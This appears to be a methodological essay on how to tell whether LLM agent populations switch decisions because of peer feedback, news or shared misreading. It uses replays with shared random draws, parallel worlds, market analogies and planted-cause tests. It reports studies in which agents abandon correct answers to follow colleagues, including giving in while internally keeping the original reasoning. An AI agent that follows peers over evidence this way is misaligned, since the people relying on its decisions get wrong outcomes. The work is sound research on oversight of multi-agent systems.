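Suppose the log shows that agent 17 switched first and told its colleagues. The company reruns the episode without agent 17, and about 600 agents switch anyway. This is weak evidence against peer feedback, because hundreds of agents would have switched based on the advisory alone. With agent 17 gone, another of them soon switches and posts much the same message.

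The expected effect is also tiny, even though 150 switches in this example depended on contact. With the branching ratio of 0.25 from the earlier estimates, one initial switch leads to an average of 1.33 switches, including itself. Even if the agents acted independently, the total would vary by about 15 switches from run to run by chance. To bring the margin of error down to 1.33 switches, the company would need about 1,000 runs of the whole population with agent 17 and another 1,000 without it.

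Overlapping influence makes single removals even less informative. Gu and colleagues estimated that four peers had only 1.16 to 1.28 times as much influence on an agent as two peers did. Removing two of the four would therefore leave 78% to 86% of their influence. In the extreme case, either of two messages is enough to persuade an agent, so masking either one alone has no effect, but masking both prevents the switch.

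It is more useful to remove groups, such as the first 30 agents to switch or everyone who posted in a particular channel. Removing one agent makes sense when no other agent could take its place, such as an agent that assigns work to the others or the only agent that tested library A for the flaw.

When a population's outcome depends heavily on early events, removing one agent can also seem to have a large effect. For example, 90% of agents might switch in a run with agent 17 and only 20% in a run without it. But two runs that both include agent 17 might differ just as much, because random draws early in a run can tip the population either way. Showing whether agent 17 mattered requires comparing averages over many runs with and without it.

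### Reusing the same random draws

Some of the variation between runs comes from the random draws the software uses to pick each piece of output. If the company reuses the original draws when it changes an input, less of the difference between runs will be due to chance.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it computes a probability p<sub>t</sub> for every candidate token t. The Gumbel-max method adds a random number U<sub>t</sub>, drawn from a fixed distribution called the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each probability. It then picks the token with the highest total:

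$$\text{next token}=\arg\max_t\,\big(\log p_t+U_t\big).$$

This method selects each token with exactly its probability p<sub>t</sub>. All the randomness comes from the numbers U<sub>t</sub>, so an analyst can save and reuse them with a different prompt. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token and recreate the numbers from it, which takes little memory.

The gain follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. Let X be 1 if an agent switches after reading a colleague's message and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y record the same for a run without the message. Then

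$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y)=\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Y)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Suppose the message raises the chance of switching from 50% to 55%, and the agent gives its decision as a single token. With separate draws, the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference is 0.2475 + 0.25, or about 0.50. With shared draws, every agent that switches without the message also switches with it, so the two runs differ for only 5% of agents. The variance falls to 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A thousand pairs of runs give a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. The experiment with separate draws in the previous section needed 10,000 runs in each group for the same precision.

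Sharing the draws has also produced large savings on real tasks. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and sharing the draws reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to simulated populations in health research, where some comparisons needed less than a tenth as many runs.

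The random draws in the replay have to line up with those in the original run, however. If all the agents share one stream of random numbers and one agent writes an extra word, every later draw is used in a different place. The company should therefore give each agent its own stream and label the draws by step and token position. Reusing the original seed works if the model regenerates its whole answer. Chatzi and colleagues point out that it doesn't work if the replay begins partway through an answer, because the draws no longer match their original positions.

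Even aligned draws help less as the texts diverge. In one example from Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds an island of treasure and ends up alone. When the researchers changed her name to Maeve and reused the draws, the next two sentences stayed almost the same, but then the plot changed and Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 edited answers to ordinary questions, reusing the draws still kept the new text closer to the original than fresh draws did. An agent that writes several pages of reasoning before it decides will probably benefit much less than the single-token example suggests.

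### Whether a particular agent would have switched

Shared draws also seem to show whether agent 17 itself would have switched if it had seen no colleagues, but the answer can depend on the sampling method. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1 for each agent, and an isolated agent switches if its number is below 0.45. For the run with peers, a programmer could have agents switch if the number is below 0.60, or if it is above 0.40. Both rules produce a 60% switching rate.

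Under the rule "below 0.60", every agent that switches alone also switches with peers, and another 15% of agents switch only with peers. Under the rule "above 0.40", only 5% of agents switch in both runs, while 55% switch only with peers and 40% only without them. Peers raise the share of agents that switch by 15 percentage points under either rule, so the choice of rule changes the conclusion about agent 17 but not the average effect. Only the sampler that the original software used gives a true replay. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, is a form of the Gumbel-max method.

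If nobody saved the random draws, an analyst can partly reconstruct them. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes an algorithm that takes an observed text and infers draws that could have produced it. Many sets of draws fit the same text, so the result is a range of possible replays.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, warn that such a replay can be misleading when the same token means something different in the new situation. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The analyst then asks what the agent would have done on meeting a lion, where option 2 is to face the animal. Inference from the token makes option 2 more likely, even though the agent showed caution by hiding from the bear. Pona and colleagues instead classify the action as cautious or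 courageous and apply that classification to the new situation. The library company could have this problem if its prompts list the libraries in varying order. It should record whether an agent switched or stayed, regardless of the option number the agent typed.

In a live population, shared draws help only for a while, because once one agent posts a different message, its readers have different prompts and their replies spread the difference further. To measure how much a whole population's outcome varies, the company needs parallel worlds, several copies of the population that start alike and don't interact with each other.

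### Thirteen models in parallel worlds

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports the largest experiment of this kind. The experiment adapts Music Lab, a 2006 study in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people download songs by unknown bands. Only some participants could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

The new version used 48 songs generated for the purpose, which the agents knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and taste in music. It chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided for each song whether to recommend it. The researchers tested 13 models and gave each model 17 separate worlds:

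| Worlds per model | Agents in each | What agents saw of earlier recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 independent | 1,440 | Nothing |
| 8 with weak influence | 720 | The number for each song, with titles in random order |
| 8 with strong influence | 720 | The number for each song, with the most recommended titles first |

In total, 168,480 agents took part. Agents in the independent world could not see their peers, so their choices show what each model's agents prefer when left alone. These preferences were already concentrated on certain songs. On a scale where 0 means that all songs are equally popular and values near 1 mean that one song gets nearly everything, the independent worlds averaged 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people in Music Lab. The figure rose to 0.71 under weak influence and 0.79 under strong influence. More than half of the final concentration was therefore present without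 any contact between agents, though an analyst who saw only the final figure might have attributed all of it to herding.

To measure how far influence moved the results, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q<sub>i</sub> is song i's share of recommendations in the independent world and p<sub>i</sub> is its share in a world with influence,

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{48}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

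D is zero when the shares are identical. If there were two songs and influence moved their shares from 50–50 to 80–20, D would be 0.19, using natural logarithms. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count because a song with no recommendations in the independent world could otherwise make D infinite.

Every model diverged from its independent world at both levels of influence. D averaged 1.19 under strong influence, about four times the human figure, and about nine times the human figure under weak influence. Models that reason step by step before answering diverged much less than the others. GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models with higher scores on a general index of capability also tended to diverge less, so these averages may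 overstate the effect for newer models.

A high D doesn't show whether influence would push the population the same way each time. For that, the researchers measured unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. With eight worlds there are 28 pairs, so

$$U=\frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\;\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\big|p_{ij}-p_{ik}\big|,$$

where p<sub>ij</sub> is the share of song i in world j. The average was 0.0239 under strong influence. That looks small, but an average song's share is only 0.0208. To make two worlds match, one would have to move about 57% of the recommendations in one of them to other songs. For the independent condition, the researchers repeatedly split the 1,440 agents into random halves, which gave a U of 0.0028, or about 7% of recommendations. Feedback therefore made the outcome far less predictable, even though every world had the same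 model, songs and instructions.

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7, which makes the models' output less random, did not reduce this effect. For the eight models without step-by-step reasoning, U rose slightly, from 0.0292 to 0.0306. Letting agents read 12 songs instead of four reduced both measures, but both stayed well above the independent baseline.

Under strong influence, the shares among Gemma 3 4B's first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with the shares among all later agents in the same world. The correlation between the independent shares and the final shares was only 0.12. For GPT-5, the two correlations were 0.89 and 0.82. Agents that share a model would agree to some extent without any influence, so the GPT-5 figures provide little evidence of influence, but Gemma's are much harder to explain without it.

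The comparison with people is less secure than the comparison between worlds. People listened to the songs, chose how many to sample and decided whether to download them, while agents read the lyrics of exactly four songs and decided whether to recommend them. In the weak-influence version, people saw a grid and agents saw a list. The researchers treat the human results only as a rough benchmark. They also found that people favoured songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, which most of the models hardly did. People may therefore have been responding partly to position in the ranked list, in which case the gap between people and models under strong influence is larger than it appears. The models also drifted back towards their independent preferences less consistently than people did.

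The two measures indicate different risks for the library company. If peer feedback always raises the switching share from 45% to about 60%, the main risk is divergence, which the company can plan for. If the share ends near 20% in some worlds and near 90% in others, unpredictability is the bigger risk.

### Dividing the switches among their causes

Suppose the company has now run its population many times under each of five conditions. In the runs with peers but no advisory, it showed agents the messages from the original episode with the passages about the advisory removed.

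| Advisory | Colleagues' switches | Base model | Agents that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Hidden | The company's | 2% |
| Present | Hidden | Others | 15% |
| Present | Hidden | The company's | 45% |
| Absent | Visible | The company's | 30% |
| Present | Visible | The company's | 60% |

If the company hides the colleagues' switches and leaves everything else in place, the share falls from 60% to 45%. Peer feedback then accounts for 15 percentage points, or the 150 switches calculated earlier. If the company removes the advisory first, the share falls to 30%, and hiding the colleagues' switches then lowers it to 2%. This calculation is also correct, but it attributes 28 points to peer feedback.

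The two figures differ because some agents would have switched for either reason. A simple check shows that this overlap needs no special explanation. Of the 98% of agents that would stay with library A if left alone, the advisory leaves 55/98 in place, and the colleagues' messages leave 70/98. If the advisory and the messages persuade agents independently, the share that stays with library A when both are present should be

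$$0.98\times\frac{55}{98}\times\frac{70}{98}\approx 0.39.$$

About 61% should then switch, close to the 60% in the table. When two causes are both needed, as in the simulated flash crashes, the difference is reversed, and removing either cause from the complete episode has a larger effect than adding it to an empty one.

One way to settle on a single figure is to average over the possible orders, a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players:

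$$\text{peers: }\frac{15+28}{2}=21.5,\qquad \text{advisory: }\frac{30+43}{2}=36.5.$$

The two averages add up to the full 58-point difference between 2% and 60%, but the figures from the individual removals don't. The average is useful for a summary, but no action by the company would prevent 21.5% of its agents from switching. Closing the channels while the advisory was circulating would have reduced switching by 15 points. The same messages would increase switching by 28 points among agents that never received the advisory.

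All of these figures have a margin of error, and the ones with peers take the most runs to estimate. If the share that switches has a standard deviation of six points across worlds, the average over eight worlds is accurate to about five points. The effect of closing the channels could then be anywhere from 10 to 20 points. Running more isolated agents would hardly narrow that range.

The 15% switching rate on other base models helps explain the advisory's effect on isolated agents. On the company's model, the advisory raises switching from 2% to 45%, a gain of 43 points. If the other models would also switch 2% of the time without the advisory, 13 of those points reflect a response that all the models share, and the other 30 come from how the company's model responds to the text. The shared response isn't necessarily justified, since models from different providers often make the same mistakes.

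This division applies only to agents that can't see one another. To divide the full 60% among the advisory, the peers and the base model, the company would need results for all eight combinations of the three. It still has to run the other models with neither the advisory nor the messages, with the messages alone, and with both.

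## Looking for reversal when there is no price

The reversal test doesn't require saved states or many copies of the population, as rerunning an episode does. In a market, a price that returns to its earlier level suggests temporary pressure, such as a large sale that someone had to complete quickly, while a price that stays at its new level suggests information. The library company could wait to see whether its 600 agents return to library A, but it needs another benchmark because no price gives them a reason to return.

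### The crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash is a useful test case because researchers later obtained a record of every trade in the E-mini future. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used it in *The Flash Crash* to study more than 15,000 trading accounts. According to the official report they quote, a fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it already owned. The program was set to supply 9% of trading volume, whatever the price. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the future had nearly regained its earlier level.

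The price fell so far because few traders could take the other side. Some accounts buy and sell all day without building up large positions, which bridges the gaps between other buyers and sellers. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, these accounts together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale. The paper cites a model by Huang and Wang in which a large enough sell order causes a crash without any bad news, because buyers come forward only once the price is low enough to compensate them for the risk.

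The recovery is consistent with temporary selling pressure, and the trading records support that explanation. But the selling began with one program that followed a fixed rule, and the most active high-frequency traders responded to price changes much as they had on the previous three days. A reversal is therefore evidence that a move carried little lasting information, but not that traders were copying one another.

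### What brings a price back

Buyers who bring a fallen price back up do so for profit, and they stand to gain more the further it has fallen. The recovery requires traders with independent views, because if everyone misjudged the share in the same way, nobody would see a bargain. It also requires traders with enough money to act, and there were too few of them on 6 May.

The library company's agents meet these conditions poorly. Copies of one base model tend to misread the advisory in the same way, so too few may disagree. An agent that rightly stays with library A gains nothing from its colleagues' mistake, and may even have a reason to follow them. A share becomes cheaper as its holders sell, but library A may become less attractive as agents leave it, because their new code and advice will concern library B. A switch can also last simply because agents that have already rewritten their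 programs have a reason not to do the work twice.

Adding a price might not help. Begin and colleagues ran prediction markets in which copies of a model could bet against a price they thought was wrong, but the markets were no more accurate than one agent working alone.

### Build-up and decay

The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and his collaborators have looked for signs of self-generated price moves that can be detected without the price coming back. In *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021) studied 300 New York stocks over five years. They defined a jump as a one-minute price change more than about four times its usual size, and grouped jumps that came close together into clusters. They counted a cluster as news-driven if it began between one minute before and four minutes after a news report about the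 company, and only 1,073 of 106,680 clusters met that definition.

Volatility, the size of price changes in either direction, hardly rose before the news-driven jumps but began to rise up to 75 minutes before the others. It also faded faster after the news-driven jumps. At a time t after a jump, the excess volatility was roughly proportional to t<sup>−p</sup>, with p about 0.68 for news-driven jumps and 0.40 for the others. Between 10 and 100 minutes after a jump, the excess would therefore fall to 21% of its earlier size if news drove the jump and 40% otherwise.

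A Hawkes process with n close to 1 can produce both speeds. If its kernel falls in proportion to u<sup>−(1+θ)</sup>, where u is the delay, the theory predicts

$$p_{\text{news}}=1-\theta,\qquad p_{\text{self-generated}}=1-2\theta.$$

Setting θ to 0.3 gives 0.7 and 0.4, close to the measured values. Marcaccioli and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether n is near 1 and treat the formulas as a convenient description.

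This method does not check whether the price returns. In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) examined 37,452 jumps and found that the build-up of volatility and the tendency of the price to change direction were separate features, so an analyst can't infer one from the other.

The method needs only a record of activity, so it could also work where there is no price. Marcaccioli and colleagues note that other researchers found similar patterns in book sales and YouTube views. The library company could plot switches per minute and look for a gradual build-up, but one episode would give weak evidence. Given one news-driven cluster and one other, Marcaccioli and colleagues' method ranked them correctly only about 72% of the time. Aubrun and colleagues add that activity may also build up before scheduled or leaked news. A jump can also look news-driven when no news was recorded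 near it. About half of the jumps they studied had the lopsided profile expected after news, but only 4.3% came within three minutes of a recorded news item.

A misread advisory would probably cause a burst with little build-up. The company would be right to conclude that something outside the population had set it off, but it could not tell from the burst's shape that the agents had misread the advisory.

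### Returning to what agents choose alone

One substitute for the price is the ranking that agents produce in isolated runs. The company can check whether the population drifts back towards it. When the library agents work alone, A ranks first, with 55% staying with A and 45% choosing B, but when they work together, B wins with 60%.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* applied this kind of test to its parallel worlds of song recommendations. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, then correlated each half's song ranking with the ranking from isolated agents. The later half excluded all earlier recommendations, so a rise in the correlation meant that later agents were choosing more like isolated agents.

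In the same calculation on the original Music Lab data, the correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 on average when people saw download counts beside songs in no particular order, and it rose in all eight worlds. When the most downloaded songs came first, it rose from 0.575 to 0.660 on average, with increases in seven of eight worlds. The human populations therefore moved back towards independent judgement in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the language models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

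Nobody in Music Lab earned money by correcting the ranking, so correction doesn't require a profit motive. Newcomers could listen to the songs and judge for themselves, and their choices can correct the ranking if those judgements are strong enough relative to the influence of the counts. The agents could also judge the lyrics for themselves, but their later choices did not reliably move the ranking back.

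The average near zero includes some models that stayed fairly close to their own preferences. Under strong influence, the five models that reason step by step had an average correlation of 0.69 between their songs' shares and the isolated shares, compared with 0.56 for people, so they had less to correct. The other eight models averaged 0.34, which left plenty of room for correction. The worlds ended after 720 agents, and the researchers do not rule out recovery over a longer run.

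The library company would have to adapt the test, because its agents keep working, while each song agent acted only once. The total of 600 switches won't fall unless agents reconsider, so the company could instead start new agents on library A, give them the advisory and let them see their colleagues' choices. The influence has faded if about 45% of the new agents switch, and persists if 60% do.

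A return to the isolated ranking shows only that agents are again choosing as they would alone. If 45% of isolated agents switch because they overlook the version number, agents in a population that settles back at 45% are making the same mistake.

### Checking decisions against the facts

The company can find that mistake by checking whether the flaw affects the version it uses. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) had both benchmarks, because they knew what their agents chose alone and which answer the facts supported. They assembled 480 cases in areas such as banking, hiring and workplace safety. In each, an agent had to approve a request, block it or send it for review. One case concerned a $5 million transfer that passed through several new, anonymous digital wallets. The paperwork was complete but the explanation was vague, so the right decision was to send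 it for review.

Four agents running on the same model first decided each case alone. The researchers then showed them scripted comments, supposedly from colleagues, that hinted at a wrong decision without stating anyone's vote. Each agent decided again and estimated what the group had privately decided.

Across nine models, agents answering alone were right 64% to 80% of the time. Reading the comments lowered accuracy in every model, by 13 to 48 percentage points. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy fell the most, from 77% to 29%. In 47% of its cases, at least three of the four agents were right alone, but at most one was right after reading the comments.

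The agents also misjudged their colleagues. Depending on the model, 56% to 77% of their estimates differed from what most of the others had decided alone. These false estimates may have contributed to the bad decisions, but models with more false estimates did not always make more bad decisions. Llama 3.1 8B misjudged the group 74% of the time and moved from the right answer to the suggested one in 13% of decisions. Qwen-2.5-7B misjudged the group less often, 56% of the time, but made that move in 42% of decisions.

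In another condition, the researchers left the comments in view and told each agent what the other three had decided alone. Of the decisions that agents had got right alone but wrong after seeing the comments, 62% to 100% were right again, depending on the model. Qwen-2.5-7B returned to 77% accuracy.

The researchers produced this apparent reversal by adding information rather than removing the source of pressure. Each agent received three more opinions, most of them correct, and may simply have followed the new majority. Qwen-2.5-7B also followed bad advice, choosing the wrong decision 61% of the time when colleagues explicitly recommended it. Sheshanarayana and colleagues accept that corrected beliefs about the group may not be the only cause of the recovery.

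The recovery also stopped at the level the agents had reached alone. About 23% of Qwen-2.5-7B's decisions were wrong both at the start and after the disclosure. The population had fully recovered by the standard of the isolated runs, but it still had its original error rate when checked against the known answers.

Llama 3.1 8B's results show why the company should not count only the agents that return. After the disclosure, the model corrected 62% of the decisions that the comments had spoiled, but its overall accuracy fell from 60% to 56% because other decisions went from right to wrong. Its accuracy was 73% without comments and 57% with neutral comments, which did not hint at an answer. Much of its loss may therefore have come from the extra text rather than from an apparent consensus.

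Checking an agent's answer against the facts cannot show why the agent moved, since it can reach the right answer by copying another agent. Facts that emerge later also cannot show whether the move was justified, since that depends on the evidence available at the time. Some decisions, such as which song to recommend, have no factual answer.

### Asking again without the peer messages

The company can also erase the messages an agent has read from its colleagues and ask it to decide again. Comparing the agent's two decisions can show whether its decision still depends on those messages, but not whether the new answer is correct.

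*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) provides some evidence that agents can give in to a group and still hold what they need to reach their original answer. Ni and Zou used questions with a hidden intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first work out that the country is Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. An agent first answered alone, then saw three scripted colleagues give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and answered again.

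At that moment, Ni and Zou examined the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a model's intermediate layers are preparing it to output. They measured how often the original intermediate step, here Spain, was among the top 100 candidates, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means the original step appeared no more often than the unrelated entity. They later repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden.

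| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score when it gave in, answer visible | Score when it gave in, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

While stating the group's answer, agents on three of the four models still clearly represented the original step when their first answer was visible, and agents on all four did when it was hidden. Ni and Zou then artificially strengthened this representation. In Qwen3.5-4B, this brought back the original answer in up to 41% of attempts, compared with 8% when they strengthened the representation of an unrelated entity. The corresponding figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%. This had little effect on the other two models.

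Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. A low score also doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded, because three of the models scored 0.04 or less when a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. The study also used only questions the models could already answer, which made up 3% to 9% of the original collection.

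In Ni and Zou's experiment, an agent's record of its own past could matter greatly. Hiding the first answer raised the rate of giving in from 8% to 89% in one model and lowered it from 90% to 71% in another. In the library case, the agent's latest record is of its switch to B, which might keep it there after the peer messages have gone. The experiment doesn't show that agents would return if their colleagues' messages disappeared, because Ni and Zou never erased those messages.

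The company therefore has to erase the messages, any notes and summaries into which agents may have copied their colleagues' claims, and the agents' own code, which now uses library B. Removing all of this while keeping the advisory recreates an isolated run. If the company instead closes the channels but leaves the agents' memories intact, it learns what closing the channels would achieve after the influence has taken effect.

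### How many of the 600 return

Suppose the company erases every trace of the peer messages, restores library A in each project and keeps the advisory. It then asks all 1,000 agents to decide again with their original random draws. In earlier isolated runs, 450 agents switched to B. If every agent that switches alone also switches when it receives peer messages, those 450 are all among the 600 that originally switched. They choose B again, and the other 150 return to A.

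That assumption can fail. One agent might notice the version number and tell its colleagues, which would keep some agents with A that would have switched alone. Let x be the number of agents that choose B both times. Then 600 − x agents return to A, while 450 − x of the 400 that had stayed now switch to B. The difference is

$$(600-x)-(450-x)=150,$$

whatever the value of x. With 1,000 agents, x can be anywhere from 50 to 450, so the number that return could be anywhere from 150 to 550. The company should ask all 1,000 agents again and report the net change.

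Fresh random draws also increase the number of agents that return to A. If every agent has the same 45% chance of switching to B on its own, about 270 of the 600 will choose B again and 330 will return to A. About 180 of the other 400 will switch to B. The net change is still 150, but an analyst who followed only the original 600 would attribute 330 returns to peer feedback.

If the peer messages stay in memory and nothing else changes, each agent decides from the same text as before. With the original random draws, it makes the same choice, so no agent returns.

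Under the market rule, the company would treat agents that return as having overreacted and agents that stay as having responded to information. That rule can fail in both directions:

| What happened | What the company observes | Verdict under the market rule | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advisory concerns an old version, and the company erases the peer messages | 150 return and 450 stay | The 450 responded to information | The 450 misread the advisory and repeat the mistake |
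| The advisory concerns an old version, and the peer messages stay in memory | Nobody returns | All 600 responded to information | 450 misread the advisory, and 150 still rely on their colleagues |
| The advisory is accurate, and 150 agents relied on a colleague's test that reproduced the flaw | 150 return after the messages disappear | The 150 overreacted | The company erased the evidence that justified their switch |
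| The advisory is accurate, and the maintainers repair library A a week later | Many agents return | Those agents overreacted | Both the switch and the return were justified |
| Agents ignore one another, each has a 60% chance of switching, and the company uses fresh draws | About 240 of the 600 return | The 240 overreacted | The returns are due to chance, and about 240 of the other 400 switch |

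The company can avoid erasing good evidence by removing only the signs of what colleagues chose. It would keep the colleague's test and its output, but delete the records of who ran it, what that agent did next and how many others had switched. If the 150 agents choose library B again, the test result was enough to persuade them. If they return to A, they had probably relied on their colleagues' choices, or on the name of the agent that reported the test.

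## Checking the tests on populations where the cause is known

The market rule fails in each of those five cases, but we can see this only because the example states what caused each move. After a real episode, the company has a test result but no known cause to check it against. It therefore needs to know in advance how often each test reports peer feedback that did not occur (a false alarm) and how often it misses feedback that did.

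Suppose a test detects feedback in 80% of the episodes that involve it and raises a false alarm in 30% of the others. If a quarter of real episodes involve feedback, the test will produce about 20 correct detections and 22 false alarms per 100 episodes, so a positive result will be wrong more often than right. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a positive result would be right 84% of the time.

Sornette measured such rates for his Hawkes method on simulated records that followed the model the method assumes. Language-model agents may not follow that model, so the company has to measure the rates on its own agents.

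### Planting the cause

The company can build test populations with the same base model, prompts and tools as its deployed agents, and give each population a cause that it has chosen:

| Planted cause | Advisory | What agents see of colleagues' switches |
|---|---|---|
| News only | Accurate, about the installed version | Nothing |
| Shared misreading only | Alarming, about an old version | Nothing |
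| Peer feedback only | None, but the company makes a few agents switch | Everything they normally see |
| Mixture | Either of the two | Everything they normally see |

Agents that see no switches should still receive their colleagues' other messages. Otherwise an analyst could identify the cause from the empty message logs. The mixtures should vary in strength, because a test that detects strong feedback may miss weak feedback.

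The company also has to check that it planted the cause it intended. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave 80% of the agents in a discussion a private objection to a policy and a false impression of what the group thought, then told them to share their thoughts while fitting in. In populations of 10 to 40 agents, 55% to 65% conformed, with no clear trend as the group grew. Peer feedback could have caused this conformity, but the prompt had supplied the false impression and the motive to conform. Running the same prompt without any colleagues would show how many agents conform anyway.

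Scripted colleagues give the most control. *LLMs Trust Their Own* used only one live language model in each trial, because live peers would have varied the pressure on it through their own accuracy, random draws and place in the speaking order. Scripts work well for measuring Δp, the effect of one message on one agent. But scripted colleagues never react, so they can't produce a cascade, and checking a branching ratio requires live agents.

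A live population can still have feedback of known strength if its agents are simple enough. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent decides whether to share a post after learning only how many of its contacts have shared it. The paper measured the response to each count separately from the full simulations. The agents have no memory and see nothing else of one another, so the measured response captures all the influence between them. The library company could build such a population, calculate its true n and check whether a Hawkes fit recovers it. A method that fails this test is unlikely to work on agents with memories and tools, though passing wouldn't guarantee that it works on them.

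Whoever plants the causes should not run the tests. The analyst should receive only the records and access that would be available after a real episode, and should fix each threshold beforehand, for example by deciding to report feedback whenever the estimate of n exceeds 0.1. The error rates must be measured on populations that were not used to set the thresholds. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) took similar precautions, with a preregistered plan and previously unused random seeds.

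The results might look like the following invented counts, which show how many of 100 populations of each kind led a test to report feedback:

| Planted cause | Hawkes fit, constant background | Hawkes fit, measured background | Waiting for agents to return | Removing contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News only | 97 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared misreading only | 98 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Peer feedback only | 99 | 85 | 3 | 93 |
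| Misreading with weak feedback | 99 | 48 | 2 | 62 |

The fit with a constant background is almost always positive and waiting for agents to return is almost always negative, whatever the cause, so neither test is useful. If a quarter of real episodes involved feedback as weak as in the last row, a positive result from the fit with a measured background would be right about 71% of the time. After a negative result, there would still be a 16% chance of feedback.

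None of the four tests distinguishes news from a shared misreading, and none should, because each agent acts on its own in both cases. The company can use the same populations to check whether its control model and its comparison with the installed version detect the misreading.

Measuring a low error rate takes many populations. If a test raises no false alarms in 20 populations without feedback, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 such populations without a false alarm. They should cover many advisories, since 60 runs on one text would measure the error rate for that text alone.

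### Why 1,000 agents count as one observation

When agents see each other's choices, the same early accident can affect all of them. A world of 1,000 such agents therefore provides only one collective outcome, and an analyst who treats its 1,000 decisions as independent will mistake chance differences for real ones.

If each agent in two identically set-up worlds switched independently with a 60% chance, the shares of agents that switched would differ by more than 4.3 percentage points only 5% of the time, so the analyst might treat any larger gap as significant. But if peer feedback makes the share vary between worlds with a standard deviation of six points, the two worlds will differ by more than 4.3 points 61% of the time. With a standard deviation of 25 points, they will do so 90% of the time. Adding agents makes this mistake more common if the worlds continue to vary as much, because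 the analyst's threshold shrinks.

The sample size that matters is the number of worlds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two conditions, at the usual 5% level, the company needs about

$$m=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

worlds in each condition, where σ is the standard deviation across worlds. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, the 0.84 limits misses to 20%, and the 2 allows for chance variation in both averages.

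| Difference to detect | Worlds per condition, σ = 6 points | Worlds per condition, σ = 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 3 | 44 |
| 10 points | 6 | 100 |
| 5 points | 23 | 400 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low. Three worlds give a poor estimate of σ, so four or five would be safer. If one condition isolates the agents, its share hardly varies when the advisory stays the same, so the company needs only about half as many worlds with contact.

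Two of the larger agent experiments count in this way. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* treated each model as one observation when comparing strong with weak influence. Strong influence increased divergence in 12 of 13 models, so the comparison rests on 13 observations, although almost 150,000 agents took part. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* ran 448 trials but analysed them in 112 blocks, each with its own combination of model, topic and seed. In the 64 blocks with the four main models, a feed of peers' popular posts raised the similarity of the agents' wording by 0.0082 (95% interval 0.0043 to 0.0121), on a scale where identical wording scores 1. Comparing conditions within each block removes differences between models and topics, which makes such a small effect easier to detect. However, the feed both showed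 agents their peers' posts and ranked those posts by likes. The comparison can't show which of the two mattered, so a planted cause should change only one thing at a time.

### Markets in which the right price is known

Experimental asset markets allow a similar check, because the researchers choose the rules and can calculate what a share is worth. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, gave each trader 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, cash earned 5% interest and a share paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability, or 0.70 on average. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.70 a period, the share's fundamental value is

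$$\frac{0.70}{0.05}=14$$

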